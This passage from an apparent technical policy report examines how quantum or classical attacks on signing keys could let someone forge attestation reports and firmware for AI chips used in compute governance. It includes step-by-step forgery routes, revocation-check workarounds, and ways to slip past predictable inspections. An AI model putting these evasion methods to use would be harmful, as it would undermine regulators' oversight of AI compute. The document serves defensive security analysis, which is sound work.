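An attacker who needs only one key may not need a quantum computer. Garrett (2026) guesses in *What do we do with keys?* that extracting a private key from a trusted platform module, the security chip that holds such keys in many ordinary computers, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. The cost for an AI processor could be quite different, but NVIDIA's threat model already excludes sophisticated physical attacks. At an assumed $30,000 per key, extracting 10,000 keys would cost $300 million. Physical extraction also becomes much cheaper if verifiers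 overlook duplicates, because one key could then replace all 10,000. Designers therefore have reason to fix that weakness before any quantum computer exists.

### If ordinary computers could break the keys

All the times above depend on quantum computers being scarce. RSA and elliptic-curve signatures withstand ordinary computers only because nobody has published a fast enough way to break them, and nobody has proved that this is impossible. If somebody found a way, an attacker could rent thousands of ordinary computers, and the number of quantum computers would no longer limit how many keys could be broken.

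This possibility became less remote in early December 2026. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government offices said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies assessed that these discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography."

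In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. According to the companies, they do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and "aren't an immediate threat to the public." The companies are withholding their methods.

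None of these organizations named the algorithms, and neither did NIST in its December 3 statement (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). As of December 6, the algorithms were still unnamed, and neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discoveries only weaken the affected standards or break them completely (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'*).

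The reassurances offer limited comfort for chip governance, because a state that spent a fortune to forge one manufacturer's certificates would not be a widespread threat, and most of the public would never notice. According to EconoTimes' *NSA Warns Future Quantum Computers Could Break Widely Used Public-Key Cryptography* (2026), the NSA also highlighted long-lived signing mechanisms and hardware roots of trust, the keys and checks built into a device. Owners may have to replace these if they cannot upgrade them.

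Anthropic says the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to its November 30 papers on lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA and some other post-quantum schemes. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers found the papers interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

#### The guesses about 256-bit curves

Outside experts have tried to work out which algorithms are affected from the NSA's technical advice. The agency told operators to look for several kinds of cryptography, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, but it did not list RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit curves such as P-256 are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers believed. He also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because the news came from AI companies and the agencies mentioned no advance in quantum hardware.

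Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident about what the same list shows. The NSA's earlier guidance already called for P-384 or RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect those choices with or without a new attack.

Two details favor Valsorda's reading. The new advice allows RSA-2048 where older equipment requires it but makes no such exception for P-256, which Garrett finds odd because standard estimates rate P-256 as stronger. On December 3, the day after Hurst wrote, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that on March 15, 2027, its browser would stop trusting the P-256 keys of certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites. Garrett notes that Chrome will still accept individual websites' P-256 keys. Google did not say that anyone had broken P-256, but its choice makes sense if breaking a key has become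 possible and is still expensive, because an attacker would then spend the money on a key that can be used to vouch for any website.

The more specific claims are hearsay. The security blog post *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256 was broken. Schneier added that cryptographers can call a scheme "broken" when it is only weaker than they had thought. No public paper describes an attack.

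*Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026) discusses a rumored algorithm that would weaken elliptic-curve keys. The best published attacks leave a 256-bit curve with 128 bits of security, and each bit lost halves the attacker's work. According to the rumor, the new algorithm lowers this to about 85 bits, which would reduce the work by a factor of roughly 7 trillion. P-384 would fall from 192 bits to 128, and RSA would be unaffected. Cook estimates that breaking one 256-bit key would then cost around $100 million, though his rough calculations ranged from $10 million to $1 billion.

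#### What a classical attack would do to the arithmetic

If the rumor were true, money would replace machine time as the limit. Breaking 10,000 device keys at $100 million each would cost $1 trillion, and breaking the whole fleet's keys would cost $100 trillion. Even at Cook's lowest figure, breaking a device key would cost hundreds of times more than Garrett guesses it would cost to extract one from a security chip. But many governments could afford $100 million to break a single certificate or firmware key, and they wouldn't need to wait for a quantum computer.

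That protection could disappear quickly. If a new discovery removed 20 more bits of security, the cost per key would fall about a millionfold, from $100 million to about $100, and breaking the keys of the whole fleet would cost $100 million.

The cost per key may also be the wrong measure. int08h asks what the attack requires besides the public key, and raises the possibility of a huge table that the attacker computes once. The first key might then cost $100 million while each later key on the same curve cost very little, so a million separate device keys would barely protect the fleet. Another possibility is that the attack needs many signatures from the same device. Device keys that sign frequent attestations would then be easier targets than a root key that has signed only a few certificates.

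Until somebody publishes the details, a designer cannot tell which of these cases applies. A mechanism that relies on there being too many keys to break should therefore not use 256-bit curves for its device keys. P-384 or RSA-3072 would serve as a stopgap under the NSA's current advice. With a post-quantum signature, the mechanism's safety would no longer depend on whether the rumor is true or how capable quantum hardware becomes.

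### What remains infeasible

An attacker with one quantum computer that breaks about 80 keys a day or fewer cannot break all the device keys of a million-chip fleet within five years, provided that no classical shortcut exists and verifiers accept each identity for only one chip at a time. Even under these conditions, this limit is no reassurance to a regulator who worries about one cluster or a few hundred smuggled chips.

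It also concerns only the device keys. One certificate key can certify every chip, so an attacker could skip the million device keys and attack the other 14 keys in the model fleet. If those were all 256-bit curve keys, a machine that broke 80 a day would recover all 14 in about four hours, and one that broke a key every ten days would need 140 days.

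## Assessing the manufacturer's certificate keys

A company that wants false reports from 10,000 chips would need about 20 months to recover their P-384 device keys, even with a fast quantum computer. The same computer could recover one P-384 intermediate key in about an hour and a half. The company could then use that key to certify device keys it generated itself, without recovering the ones inside its chips.

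The model fleet has one root key and ten intermediate keys. Vendors' real chains differ in depth, key types and the number of chips under each key, and these details determine which key an attacker should break.

### The chains behind real chips

Gu and colleagues found a root certificate at the top of the H100's certificate chain, followed by a model certificate, a provisioner certificate and a device identity certificate for the individual chip. The fifth certificate is for an attestation key, which the chip derives from a secret in its fuses and the fingerprints of its firmware. The device key certifies the attestation key, which signs the reports. An attacker with the device key can certify an attestation key of their own, so this extra layer doesn't make forgery harder.

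*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes the device key as a 384-bit elliptic-curve key that NVIDIA burns into each chip. NVIDIA keeps the public key and destroys every copy of the private key outside the chip.

The keys higher in the chain are probably P-384 too, judging by NVIDIA's other products. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists P-384 for all five components that sign attestations in a GB200 switch system. IETF's *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API* reproduces the certificate of a P-384 key that signs reference values for an NVIDIA network card. The certificate is valid from 2025 through 2039, and the length of its signature shows that the intermediate key above it is also 384-bit. Anyone with an H100 can check the GPU chain directly, since every certificate includes its key's type and expiry date.

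NVIDIA also says that a central service manages the root key for the security chip in one of its switch trays, and that NVIDIA's headquarters holds the intermediate key below it. Each factory has several provisioning keys, which certify individual devices. The names of the H100's certificates suggest a similar arrangement, with one model key covering every H100 and each provisioner key covering part of production.

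The H100's confidential mode works only with a CPU that isolates virtual machines, such as one with AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX. A verifier checking a whole server therefore has to check the CPU's certificate chain as well as the GPU's.

AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) specifies RSA-4096 for both the root and intermediate keys, whose certificates last 25 years. Each product line has its own pair, except Siena, which shares Genoa's. The chips' own keys are P-384, with certificates that last seven years. A chip's key changes when its firmware version changes, so each certificate covers one chip at one version. AMD creates these certificates on request, so its intermediate key must be available for regular use. AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) adds another intermediate key for each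 product to certify the keys that AMD issues through cloud providers.

Intel's certificate chain for SGX, its older technology for isolating programs, also serves TDX and uses P-256 at every level. Intel created the root key in 2018, and its certificate runs to the end of 2049. Two intermediate keys, whose certificates last 15 years, certify the keys of individual machines.

| Key | Holder | Type | Certificate lifetime | What it covers |
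|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPU root | Probably a central NVIDIA service | Probably P-384 | Unconfirmed | Every GPU model below it |
| NVIDIA model key | Probably NVIDIA headquarters | Probably P-384 | Unconfirmed | One GPU model |
| NVIDIA provisioner key | Probably a factory | Probably P-384 | Unconfirmed | Part of one model's production |
| H100 device key | The chip | P-384 | Unconfirmed | One chip |
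| AMD root | AMD | RSA-4096 | 25 years | One product line, or two for Genoa and Siena |
| AMD intermediate | AMD | RSA-4096 | 25 years | The same chips as the root |
| AMD chip key | The chip | P-384 | 7 years | One chip at one firmware version |
| Intel root | Intel | P-256 | To the end of 2049 | All SGX and TDX machines |
| Intel intermediate | Intel | P-256 | 15 years | One of two groups of machines |

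These lifetimes offer little protection against a quantum computer. Even a trapped-ion machine that took 200 days to break a P-384 key would need less than 4% of the network-card certificate's 15-year lifetime.

### Forging a chip

Suppose the attacker chooses one of the H100's provisioner keys. The forgery then takes five steps:

1. Copy the public key from the provisioner certificate. NVIDIA's driver supplies this certificate, along with the model and root certificates, so the attacker does not have to open a chip.
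2. Recover the private key with Shor's algorithm. This is the only step that needs a quantum computer.
3. Generate a new key pair on an ordinary computer, write a device identity certificate for it, and sign the certificate with the provisioner key. The certificate can describe a real chip or an invented one.
4. Generate another key pair to serve as the attestation key, and certify it with the new device key.
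5. Wait for the verifier's random number, put it in a report that lists approved firmware, and sign the report with the new attestation key.

The attacker can find the approved fingerprints in the reference values that NVIDIA publishes through an online service. The IETF shows how to download a set with a single web request. The attacker therefore doesn't need to break the reference-value key, because they can copy the values that the verifier checks for into a forged report.

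The verifier then makes its usual checks:

| What the verifier checks | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Root certificate | Its own trusted copy |
| Model and provisioner certificates | Genuine certificates with genuine signatures |
| Device identity certificate | A valid signature from the provisioner key |
| Revocation status | No revocation, if the forger has copied a real chip's serial number |
| Attestation certificate | A valid signature from the forger's device key |
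| Attestation report | A valid signature and the correct random number |
| Firmware fingerprints | A match with NVIDIA's signed reference values |

Only the revocation check consults NVIDIA about the chip's certificate. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes an online service that reports the current status of device certificates using a standard protocol. A request identifies a certificate by its issuer and serial number and doesn't include the chip's public key. If the forger copies the serial number from a real chip's certificate that was signed with the same provisioner key, the service will look up the genuine certificate and report that it is in good standing.

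An invented chip is riskier for the forger, because its serial number won't match any certificate that NVIDIA issued. The protocol lets a service answer "good" whenever it has no record of a revocation, but it also lets the service reject numbers that the manufacturer never issued. A forger who owns a few genuine chips can avoid this risk by using those chips' serial numbers, although a verifier that checks for duplicates would limit how often the forger could reuse each one.

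AMD gives every chip certificate the serial number zero, so a standard revocation list, which identifies certificates by serial number, can't single out one chip. AMD also doesn't store the certificates it creates, so a suspected forgery can't be checked against an archive of issued certificates.

However, a verifier can detect this forgery by requesting the chip's certificate directly from AMD. AMD's service returns an error if the chip is invented, and if the chip is real, it returns a certificate with the genuine public key, which won't match the signature on the forged report. A verifier that accepts whatever certificate the server's owner supplies doesn't have this protection. Direct requests work only if the attacker can't impersonate AMD's website, so the keys that secure the website matter too.

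### Whether to attack the root or an intermediate

The best key to break first may be an intermediate key, even though the root key is the most powerful in the chain. An intermediate key that has certified 100,000 real chips can also certify any number of false ones. An attacker who only wants convincing false chips therefore needs just one intermediate key, and the best choice is the one that takes the least machine time to break.

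The times below extend the earlier estimates to longer keys. The superconducting machine has Google's gate speed and runs the recent circuit that factors RSA-2048 with under a billion Toffoli gates. The cat-qubit machine is the small design, with 20,000 to 30,000 qubits for the shorter keys. Both machines would need more qubits for the longer keys.

| Chain | Machine | Root | One intermediate | All ten intermediates |
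|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-4096 root, P-384 intermediates | Superconducting | 33 hours | 1.5 hours | 15 hours |
| RSA-4096 root, P-384 intermediates | Cat qubits | 25 days | 5.1 hours | 51 hours |
| P-384 throughout | Superconducting | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 15 hours |
| P-384 throughout | Cat qubits | 5.1 hours | 5.1 hours | 51 hours |
| RSA-4096 root and intermediates | Superconducting | 33 hours | 33 hours | 14 days |
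| RSA-4096 root and intermediates | Cat qubits | 25 days | 25 days | 250 days |

#### An RSA-4096 root

If the intermediates use P-384, an RSA-4096 root adds almost no protection. The superconducting machine could break all ten intermediates in less than half the time it would need for the root. The root would be faster to break only if the attacker needed more than about 22 intermediates on the superconducting machine, or about 120 on the cat-qubit machine. A manufacturer who wants the protection of RSA-4096 has to use it at every level that can certify a chip.

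AMD does use it for both of its upper levels, so the root and intermediate keys in its main chain take equally long to break. They also cover the same chips, but the root key gives an attacker more control. According to AMD, the intermediate key can sign only certificates, while the root key can also sign revocation lists. An attacker with the root key could create a new intermediate and, if AMD revoked it, show verifiers a false revocation list that leaves it out.

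AMD's chip keys are the easier target for an attacker who needs only a few identities. The superconducting machine could break 22 of these P-384 keys in the time it takes to break one RSA-4096 key, and the cat-qubit machine could break nearly 120. An early machine might also be too small to break RSA-4096. P-384 needs about 2,000 logical qubits in one published design, and extrapolating from published RSA figures suggests that RSA-4096 needs about 2,700. An attacker whose machine could break P-384 but not RSA-4096 could impersonate individual AMD chips but could not certify new ones.

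A firmware update would normally force this attacker to start again, because it changes the chip's key. But AMD lets customers request certificates for firmware versions it has not yet released, so they can prepare for updates. An attacker who knows the chip's identifier could request these certificates too, read the future public keys from them, and break those keys in advance.

#### P-384 throughout

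If NVIDIA's GPU chain uses P-384 at every level, each key takes the same time to break. The root then looks like the obvious key to attack first, because it covers every model and remains useful if NVIDIA revokes an intermediate.

The revocation check may still make a provisioner key the better target. An attacker who has only the root key has to create a false model or provisioner key before certifying any chips. A status request includes a fingerprint of the key that issued the certificate, and NVIDIA's service would have no record of the false key. An attacker with a genuine provisioner key has to forge only the chip's own certificates.

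This advantage disappears if the verifier has no network connection. Nertney describes a local option for sites without a connection and warns that their revocation data may be out of date. An attacker facing such a verifier could break the root and gain the wider reach with no added disadvantage.

#### Intel and the 256-bit curves

Intel's keys would be the quickest of the three vendors' to break. The superconducting machine would need about 26 minutes for either the root or an intermediate, so an attacker would naturally target the root unless a status check made the intermediate a better choice. Intel's keys are also the most exposed if the rumored attack on 256-bit curves is real. Even at the rumored cost, a government might pay to break a root that certifies every TDX server until 2049.

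The time needed to imitate a complete server therefore depends on its processor. A forger would need about two hours to break one NVIDIA key and one Intel key, but about 35 hours if the imitated server had an AMD processor instead. If the verifier accepts either type, the forger will choose Intel. A forger who already owns a real server can use its processor's genuine attestation and forge only the GPU's.

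#### Forging the verdict instead

A regulator might rely on a verdict from NVIDIA's remote verification service instead of examining the certificates itself. Nertney explains that the service signs each verdict with a key whose certificate lasts 24 hours. An attacker who broke that key could sign favorable verdicts without forging a chip.

The signing key's one-day lifetime helps against slow machines. If the key were P-384, an attacker with the superconducting machine could break it in an hour and a half and use it for the rest of the day, while the trapped-ion machine would finish more than six months after the key expired. But a longer-lived key has to certify each day's signing key, and the attacker could break that one instead, so a manufacturer that shortens the life of one key also has to examine the keys above it in the certificate chain.

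### The DigiNotar break-in

In 2011, an intruder gained the signing power of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority that vouched for websites, including many that belonged to the Dutch government. The intruder entered the company's network in June and used its systems to issue at least 531 fraudulent certificates, including one valid for all of Google's sites. Someone then used the Google certificate to intercept the traffic of people in Iran. The security company Fox-IT later found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all of them Iranian, had encountered the certificate.

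Browsers accepted the certificate because its signature was genuine. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and revoked the false certificates it knew of, but it missed the Google one. A user in Iran exposed the fraud in late August by reporting a warning from Google's Chrome browser. Chrome had a built-in list of the keys allowed to certify Google's sites, and DigiNotar's wasn't on it. Other browsers gave no warning because they had no such list.

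DigiNotar then changed its status service to answer "revoked" for any serial number it had no record of. This worked because the intruder's certificates had new serial numbers. The same change would not stop a chip forger who copied a genuine chip's serial number.

Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists of trusted authorities, and the company was bankrupt before the end of September. Websites could replace their certificates with ones from other authorities, but chip owners don't have that option, because only the manufacturer can vouch that it made a chip. If NVIDIA revoked a provisioner key, the genuine chips that depend on it would fail their checks along with the forged ones. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* advises users whose GPU has a revoked certificate in its chain to stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement, which is reasonable for one chip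 but not for 100,000.

A quantum attacker would also be harder to trace than DigiNotar's intruder. Fox-IT could examine the servers that had issued the false certificates, but a forger who has recovered the manufacturer's private key can sign on their own computer and leave no evidence on the manufacturer's systems.

### What forged certificates cannot do

A forged certificate deceives only the verifier. A real chip does not use the certificate to determine what to run, so a forger would need other keys to install unapproved firmware or license a chip that lacks permission to operate.

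Forged reports also can't supply computing power. A data center that claims 10,000 chips but has only 5,000 will still draw too little electricity and work too slowly for 10,000, and an inspector can count the machines on site.

Manufacturers can fix verifiers much more easily than chips. The root certificate that NVIDIA's verifier trusts is a file shipped with the software, so an update can replace it. But the verifier's owner has to know something is wrong before installing an emergency replacement, and forgeries will pass until then.

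A regulator could also detect the forgery by checking each chip's public key against a list of genuine device keys. Chrome used a list in much the same way to detect the DigiNotar certificate. NVIDIA already keeps the public key of every H100, but none of the steps Nertney described in 2023 for NVIDIA's verification service compares a chip's key with that record. With such a comparison, a forged certificate would fail even if its signature and serial number were correct, because the forger's new public key would not be on the list. The attacker would then have to break device keys one by one. The regulator would have to obtain the list before anyone could forge certificates, and store it where an attacker could not add to it. If the list were protected by an RSA or elliptic-curve signature, the attacker could break that signing key instead.

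## Assessing firmware-signing keys

Unlike a forged certificate, a forged firmware signature can change what a chip runs. Anyone who recovers a firmware-signing key can make every chip that accepts its signatures run code the manufacturer never approved.

NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs check part of their firmware with an RSA-3072 key. By extension from the earlier RSA-2048 estimates, a superconducting quantum computer would need about 14 hours to break that key, and the small cat-qubit machine about 11 days.

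### How secure boot works

Secure boot starts with the boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer builds into the silicon, where nobody can change it. The chip runs this program whenever the power comes on. The boot ROM needs a public key, or the fingerprint of one, that the chip's owner can't replace. Manufacturers often keep the fingerprint in fuses, bits that a chip can switch from 0 to 1 but never back. NVIDIA's *Secure Boot*, a guide to the company's Jetson embedded computers, explains that a fuse value of 1 can become 3 or 5 but not 4, because 4 would require resetting the last bit to 0.

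Caliptra is an open-source security core that manufacturers can build into data-center chips. CHIPS Alliance, the industry group that maintains it, publishes the code of its boot ROM, so anyone can follow the sequence:

1. The boot ROM loads a bundle that contains the firmware, the public keys and the signatures.
2. It hashes the public keys and compares the result with the fingerprint in the fuses. If they differ, the boot fails, so an attacker can't simply supply a key of their own.
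3. It uses the public keys to check the signatures on a short header.
4. It checks the rest of the bundle against the header. The header contains the fingerprint of a table, and the table contains the fingerprint of each piece of firmware. As CHIPS Alliance explains, signing the header is therefore enough to protect everything.
5. It compares the security version in the header with a counter in the fuses and refuses anything older.
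6. It starts the firmware, which checks and starts the next piece.

The counter stops an attacker from reinstalling a flawed release, whose signature remains valid even after the manufacturer fixes the problem. The manufacturer gives the corrected release a higher security version. Once the chip has blown another fuse to match, it no longer accepts the flawed release.

NVIDIA's data-center GPUs follow a similar sequence. The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes a dedicated security processor on Hopper and Blackwell that starts from its own boot ROM. The host computer's driver then sends it the location of the next piece of firmware, along with a fingerprint, an RSA-3072 public key and a signature. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which checks and loads the GPU's main firmware. The documentation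 doesn't explain how the security processor recognizes the right public key, but it must compare the key with something already in the chip, or anyone could send their own. In *Ascend-CC* (2024), a research design for Huawei's AI processors, the chip also checks at start-up that the firmware was signed with the manufacturer's root key.

### Installing a forged image

Manufacturers want to ship the same firmware to every customer, so all chips of one model normally trust the same key. The superconducting machine could break that key in 14 hours, but it would need about 170 years to break all the model fleet's device keys if they were P-384.

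The attacker can copy the RSA public key from the firmware file that the driver reads. After recovering the private key, the attacker alters a genuine release, perhaps to skip a location or license check, and signs the result. This still takes skilled engineering, because the attacker has to understand the firmware well enough to change it without breaking it. If the manufacturer encrypts the firmware, the attacker also has to extract a decryption key from a chip, which Shor's algorithm doesn't help with.

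The version counter offers no protection, because the version number is part of what the attacker signs. If the chip's firmware can advance the counter, a forged image could also push it so high that the chip would reject every later release from the manufacturer.

An attacker who owns the chips can easily install firmware once they have forged its signature. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA typically packages GPU firmware with its driver, so the owner only has to replace a file on their own computer and restart the GPU. An outside attacker would first have to break into that computer.

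In 2021, graphics card owners quickly took advantage of an NVIDIA driver that let them bypass a restriction. NVIDIA had limited how fast its RTX 3060 card could mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum, using a check that involved the driver, the chip and the firmware. It then accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating and miners could keep using them. Nobody had to forge a signature, because NVIDIA had released the driver itself, but an attacker who broke the signing key could produce such a release deliberately.

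### What a verifier can still see

Forged firmware may still be detectable. In addition to checking the firmware's signature, many chips use measured boot, in which the boot ROM computes a hash of the firmware before starting it and the chip includes that hash in its attestations.

In Caliptra, the boot ROM uses the chip's secret and the fingerprint of the first firmware stage to create a new key pair. It writes the fingerprint into a certificate for the new key, signs the certificate with a key that belongs to the chip, and blocks access to that signing key before the firmware starts. The CHIPS Alliance (2025) specification also provides a separate certificate for the next stage.

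Forged firmware would pass the signature check, but its fingerprint would differ from that of every approved release. The boot ROM would sign a certificate containing this fingerprint before the firmware started running, and the firmware would have no access to the key needed to sign a replacement certificate. A verifier that compared the fingerprint with the manufacturer's reference values would reject the chip.

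This works only if permanent code takes the first measurement. If firmware that the owner can replace does the measuring, or can freely use the device key, a forged version can report whatever fingerprint the verifier expects. The H100 derives its attestation key partly from firmware fingerprints, which is a good sign. But Gu and colleagues found that some of the handoffs between its security components are not visible from outside, so outsiders would find it hard to confirm which component measures which.

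AMD's server processors offer less protection here. The key that signs their reports depends on the version number of AMD's firmware, not on its fingerprint. A forged image that declares an approved version number should therefore receive the genuine key for that version, and AMD's certificate would authenticate that key. On older models, an attacker would gain even more from a single key. *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021) found that the key for checking the security processor's firmware was also AMD's root certificate key. Zen 3 processors use a separate key for the part of the firmware that isolates virtual machines.

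A measurement describes the firmware a chip loaded when it last started. If inspections come at predictable times, an owner can start the chips with approved firmware, pass the inspection, and restart them with the forged version. To prevent this, the regulator would have to request attestations at unpredictable times and require each answer in less time than a restart takes.

### When the attacker needs a second key

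If these conditions hold, the attacker needs one key to run the modified firmware and another to hide it.

| Situation | Keys the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Nobody asks for attestations | Firmware-signing key |
| Inspections come at predictable times | Firmware-signing key |
| Replaceable firmware can use the device key | Firmware-signing key |
| Permanent code measures the firmware, and the verifier checks reference values at unpredictable times | Firmware-signing key and one certificate key |
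| The verifier also compares device keys with its own list | Firmware-signing key, plus either the reference-value key or one device key per chip |

Breaking the second key adds little machine time. A P-384 intermediate key takes the superconducting machine 1.5 hours, which brings the total from 14 hours to just under 16. The total on the small cat-qubit machine stays at about 11 days. Requiring two keys is therefore a weak defense if a quantum computer can break both.

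The reference-value key is an obvious choice for the second key, since the attacker could use it to add the forged firmware's fingerprint to the approved list. The chips could then report their firmware accurately and still pass the check. For an NVIDIA network card, this key is P-384, so it would take no longer to break than an intermediate key.

However, the attacker also has to get the false list to the verifier. A verifier that downloads reference values from NVIDIA would receive the genuine list unless the attacker could impersonate NVIDIA's server. But the owner of the chips normally supplies their certificates and reports, so an owner with an intermediate key can give the verifier forged ones. That makes an intermediate key the better choice against most verifiers.

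The choice changes if the verifier has its own list of genuine device keys. The attacker could break the device keys of the chips involved, which would take the superconducting machine about a month for 500 chips. A forged reference list would cover all the chips at once, if the attacker could deliver it, but anyone who compared it with the manufacturer's copy would find the extra fingerprint.

The reference-value key has a more limited use on its own. The attacker could put an old release with a known flaw back on the approved list, then exploit the flaw. The attack needs no forged firmware, but it fails on any chip whose counter already blocks the old release.

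### Three signing failures

Attackers have obtained forged or stolen signatures before, without a quantum computer.

#### Flame

In May 2012, researchers reported finding Flame, a spying program, on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East. It spread across local networks disguised as a Windows update, with a signature that Windows traced to Microsoft.

The makers of the Flame malware forged a certificate without stealing a Microsoft key. They exploited a Microsoft licensing service that still signed certificates using MD5, a hash function so weak that an attacker can construct two inputs with the same hash. The attackers prepared two certificates with matching hashes, one harmless and one able to sign software. The service signed the harmless one, and they copied its signature onto the other.

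Flame is the closest precedent for a quantum forgery, because its attackers forged a signature mathematically instead of stealing the signing key. Their attack was harder in one respect, because unlike a quantum attacker, they needed Microsoft's service to sign something they had prepared and had to predict details such as the certificate's serial number.

Flame infected only about 1,000 computers by early estimates, although a huge number of Windows machines would have accepted its signature. Its makers seem to have chosen their targets carefully, so the low count of known victims is a poor guide to how many machines someone could attack with a broken key. Microsoft blocked the attack in early June with an update that made Windows distrust the certificates involved, but no update can rewrite a key fingerprint in a chip's fuses.

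#### MSI

A ransomware gang broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, in 2023 and published stolen files. The firmware security company Binarly found that the files included firmware-signing keys for 57 MSI products and Intel Boot Guard keys for 116. Boot Guard is Intel's form of secure boot for PCs. The PC maker puts a fingerprint of its own key into the machine's fuses, so MSI could not replace the leaked Boot Guard keys on machines it had already sold.

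An AI chip whose fuses contain the fingerprint of an RSA key would be in the same position after a quantum attack, except that the attack might go unnoticed. MSI's customers found out because the gang published the keys, but a government that recovered a firmware key with a quantum computer would have a strong reason to keep that secret.

#### PKfail

In 2024 Binarly reported that hundreds of PC and server models from competing brands relied on test keys that their makers should have replaced before sale. The keys came from American Megatrends, which supplies firmware to many computer makers, and some had "DO NOT TRUST" in their names. The private half of one had been on GitHub since 2022, protected by a four-character password. Binarly called the problem PKfail, after the platform key, which controls what software a PC may start, and found affected firmware from as early as 2012.

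The PC brands affected by PKfail did not know they shared a weakness, because each had inherited it from the same supplier. Assessments of chip-governance keys should therefore count all the devices that trust a public key, regardless of brand. If two AI chips contain the same supplier's security component and trust the same key, breaking that key exposes both. Careful key handling would have prevented PKfail, but it would not protect against Shor's algorithm. PC makers could replace the platform key with a firmware update because PCs store it in rewritable memory.

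### Which chips check post-quantum signatures

A post-quantum signature would stop an attacker with a quantum computer from forging firmware, provided the chip rejects firmware without one. The hash-based schemes LMS, XMSS and SLH-DSA are candidates, as is the lattice-based ML-DSA. Several security cores can already check signatures from at least one of these schemes, but the most widely used AI chips apparently don't check any.

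| Design | Firmware signature | Is the post-quantum check compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Hopper and Blackwell GPUs | RSA-3072 | None documented |
| NVIDIA Jetson Orin | RSA-3072, P-256, P-521 or XMSS | No, the device maker chooses |
| Caliptra 1.x | P-384, with LMS available | No, a fuse setting can turn it off |
| Caliptra 2.x | P-384 together with LMS or ML-DSA | Yes |
| OpenTitan Earl Grey | P-256, with SLH-DSA available | No, the manufacturer chooses |

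**NVIDIA.** A June patch by Hubbard (2026) for the Linux driver still reads an RSA key and signature from Hopper and Blackwell firmware. Some other NVIDIA products have post-quantum checking. NVIDIA's *Security Keys List* includes XMSS for Jetson Orin, which is used in robots and other machines. The list omits XMSS for the newer Jetson Thor, although NVIDIA's *Fuse Configuration File* offers it in instructions that refer to Thor. Thor accepts firmware signed with any of 16 approved keys. Adding an XMSS key to a chip's approved keys doesn't help while the chip still accepts an RSA key whose public half is known.

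The first version of Caliptra appeared in February 2024 with support for LMS, and version 2.0 added ML-DSA, according to a roadmap by CHIPS Alliance (2025). A comparison of the specifications by CHIPS Alliance shows that the early versions had a fuse setting that let a chip check only the elliptic-curve signature. On a chip with that setting, an attacker would need to break only one P-384 key. In version 2, the boot ROM checks both kinds of signature, so breaking the elliptic-curve key is no longer enough.

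AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA founded the Caliptra project, but that doesn't establish which of their processors contain Caliptra, or which version. Intel has said it plans to move firmware signing to quantum-resistant algorithms. A regulator should ask each manufacturer which signatures a particular chip's boot ROM requires, because a manufacturer could say it supports quantum-resistant signatures even if that feature is switched off on the chip.

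**OpenTitan** is an open-source design for separate security chips, which can guard a server's start-up but are not AI processors. *Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan* describes a complete SLH-DSA signature check in the boot ROM of the first Earl Grey chip samples, which arrived in 2024. Each manufacturer decides whether to turn the check on, according to *Future of PQC on OpenTitan*. Manufacturers can also give different products different root keys, according to OpenTitan's *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)*. This limits how many chips a single broken key exposes.

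### What the NSA requires, and by when

The strictest public rules are in CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms for US national security systems, which include military and intelligence networks. NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) allows firmware to be signed with LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA-87, the strongest version of ML-DSA. It does not approve SLH-DSA for any use, so Earl Grey's post-quantum option would not qualify. OpenTitan's *Secure Boot* now lists support for ML-DSA-87, which is approved.

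Three dates apply, with some exceptions:

- From January 1, 2027, new purchases for these systems must comply. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reported on December 2 that this deadline still stood.
- By December 31, 2030, agencies must phase out equipment that cannot support the new algorithms.
- By December 31, 2031, use of the new algorithms becomes mandatory.

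The NSA wanted firmware signing to switch to post-quantum algorithms first. It expected some products with long-lived signatures to switch in 2025, using LMS or XMSS rather than waiting for approved versions of ML-DSA. Ivezic (2026), in *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report*, writes that MITRE, a research organization, found post-quantum key exchange already shipping in products, while post-quantum signatures were less far along.

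These rules bind only national security systems and the companies that sell to them. Private data centers can keep buying chips that check RSA signatures, and so can foreign companies that a regulator wants to monitor. The rules may still help indirectly if manufacturers decide that making one compliant chip for everyone is cheaper than making two versions.

### Why chips already sold may keep the old key

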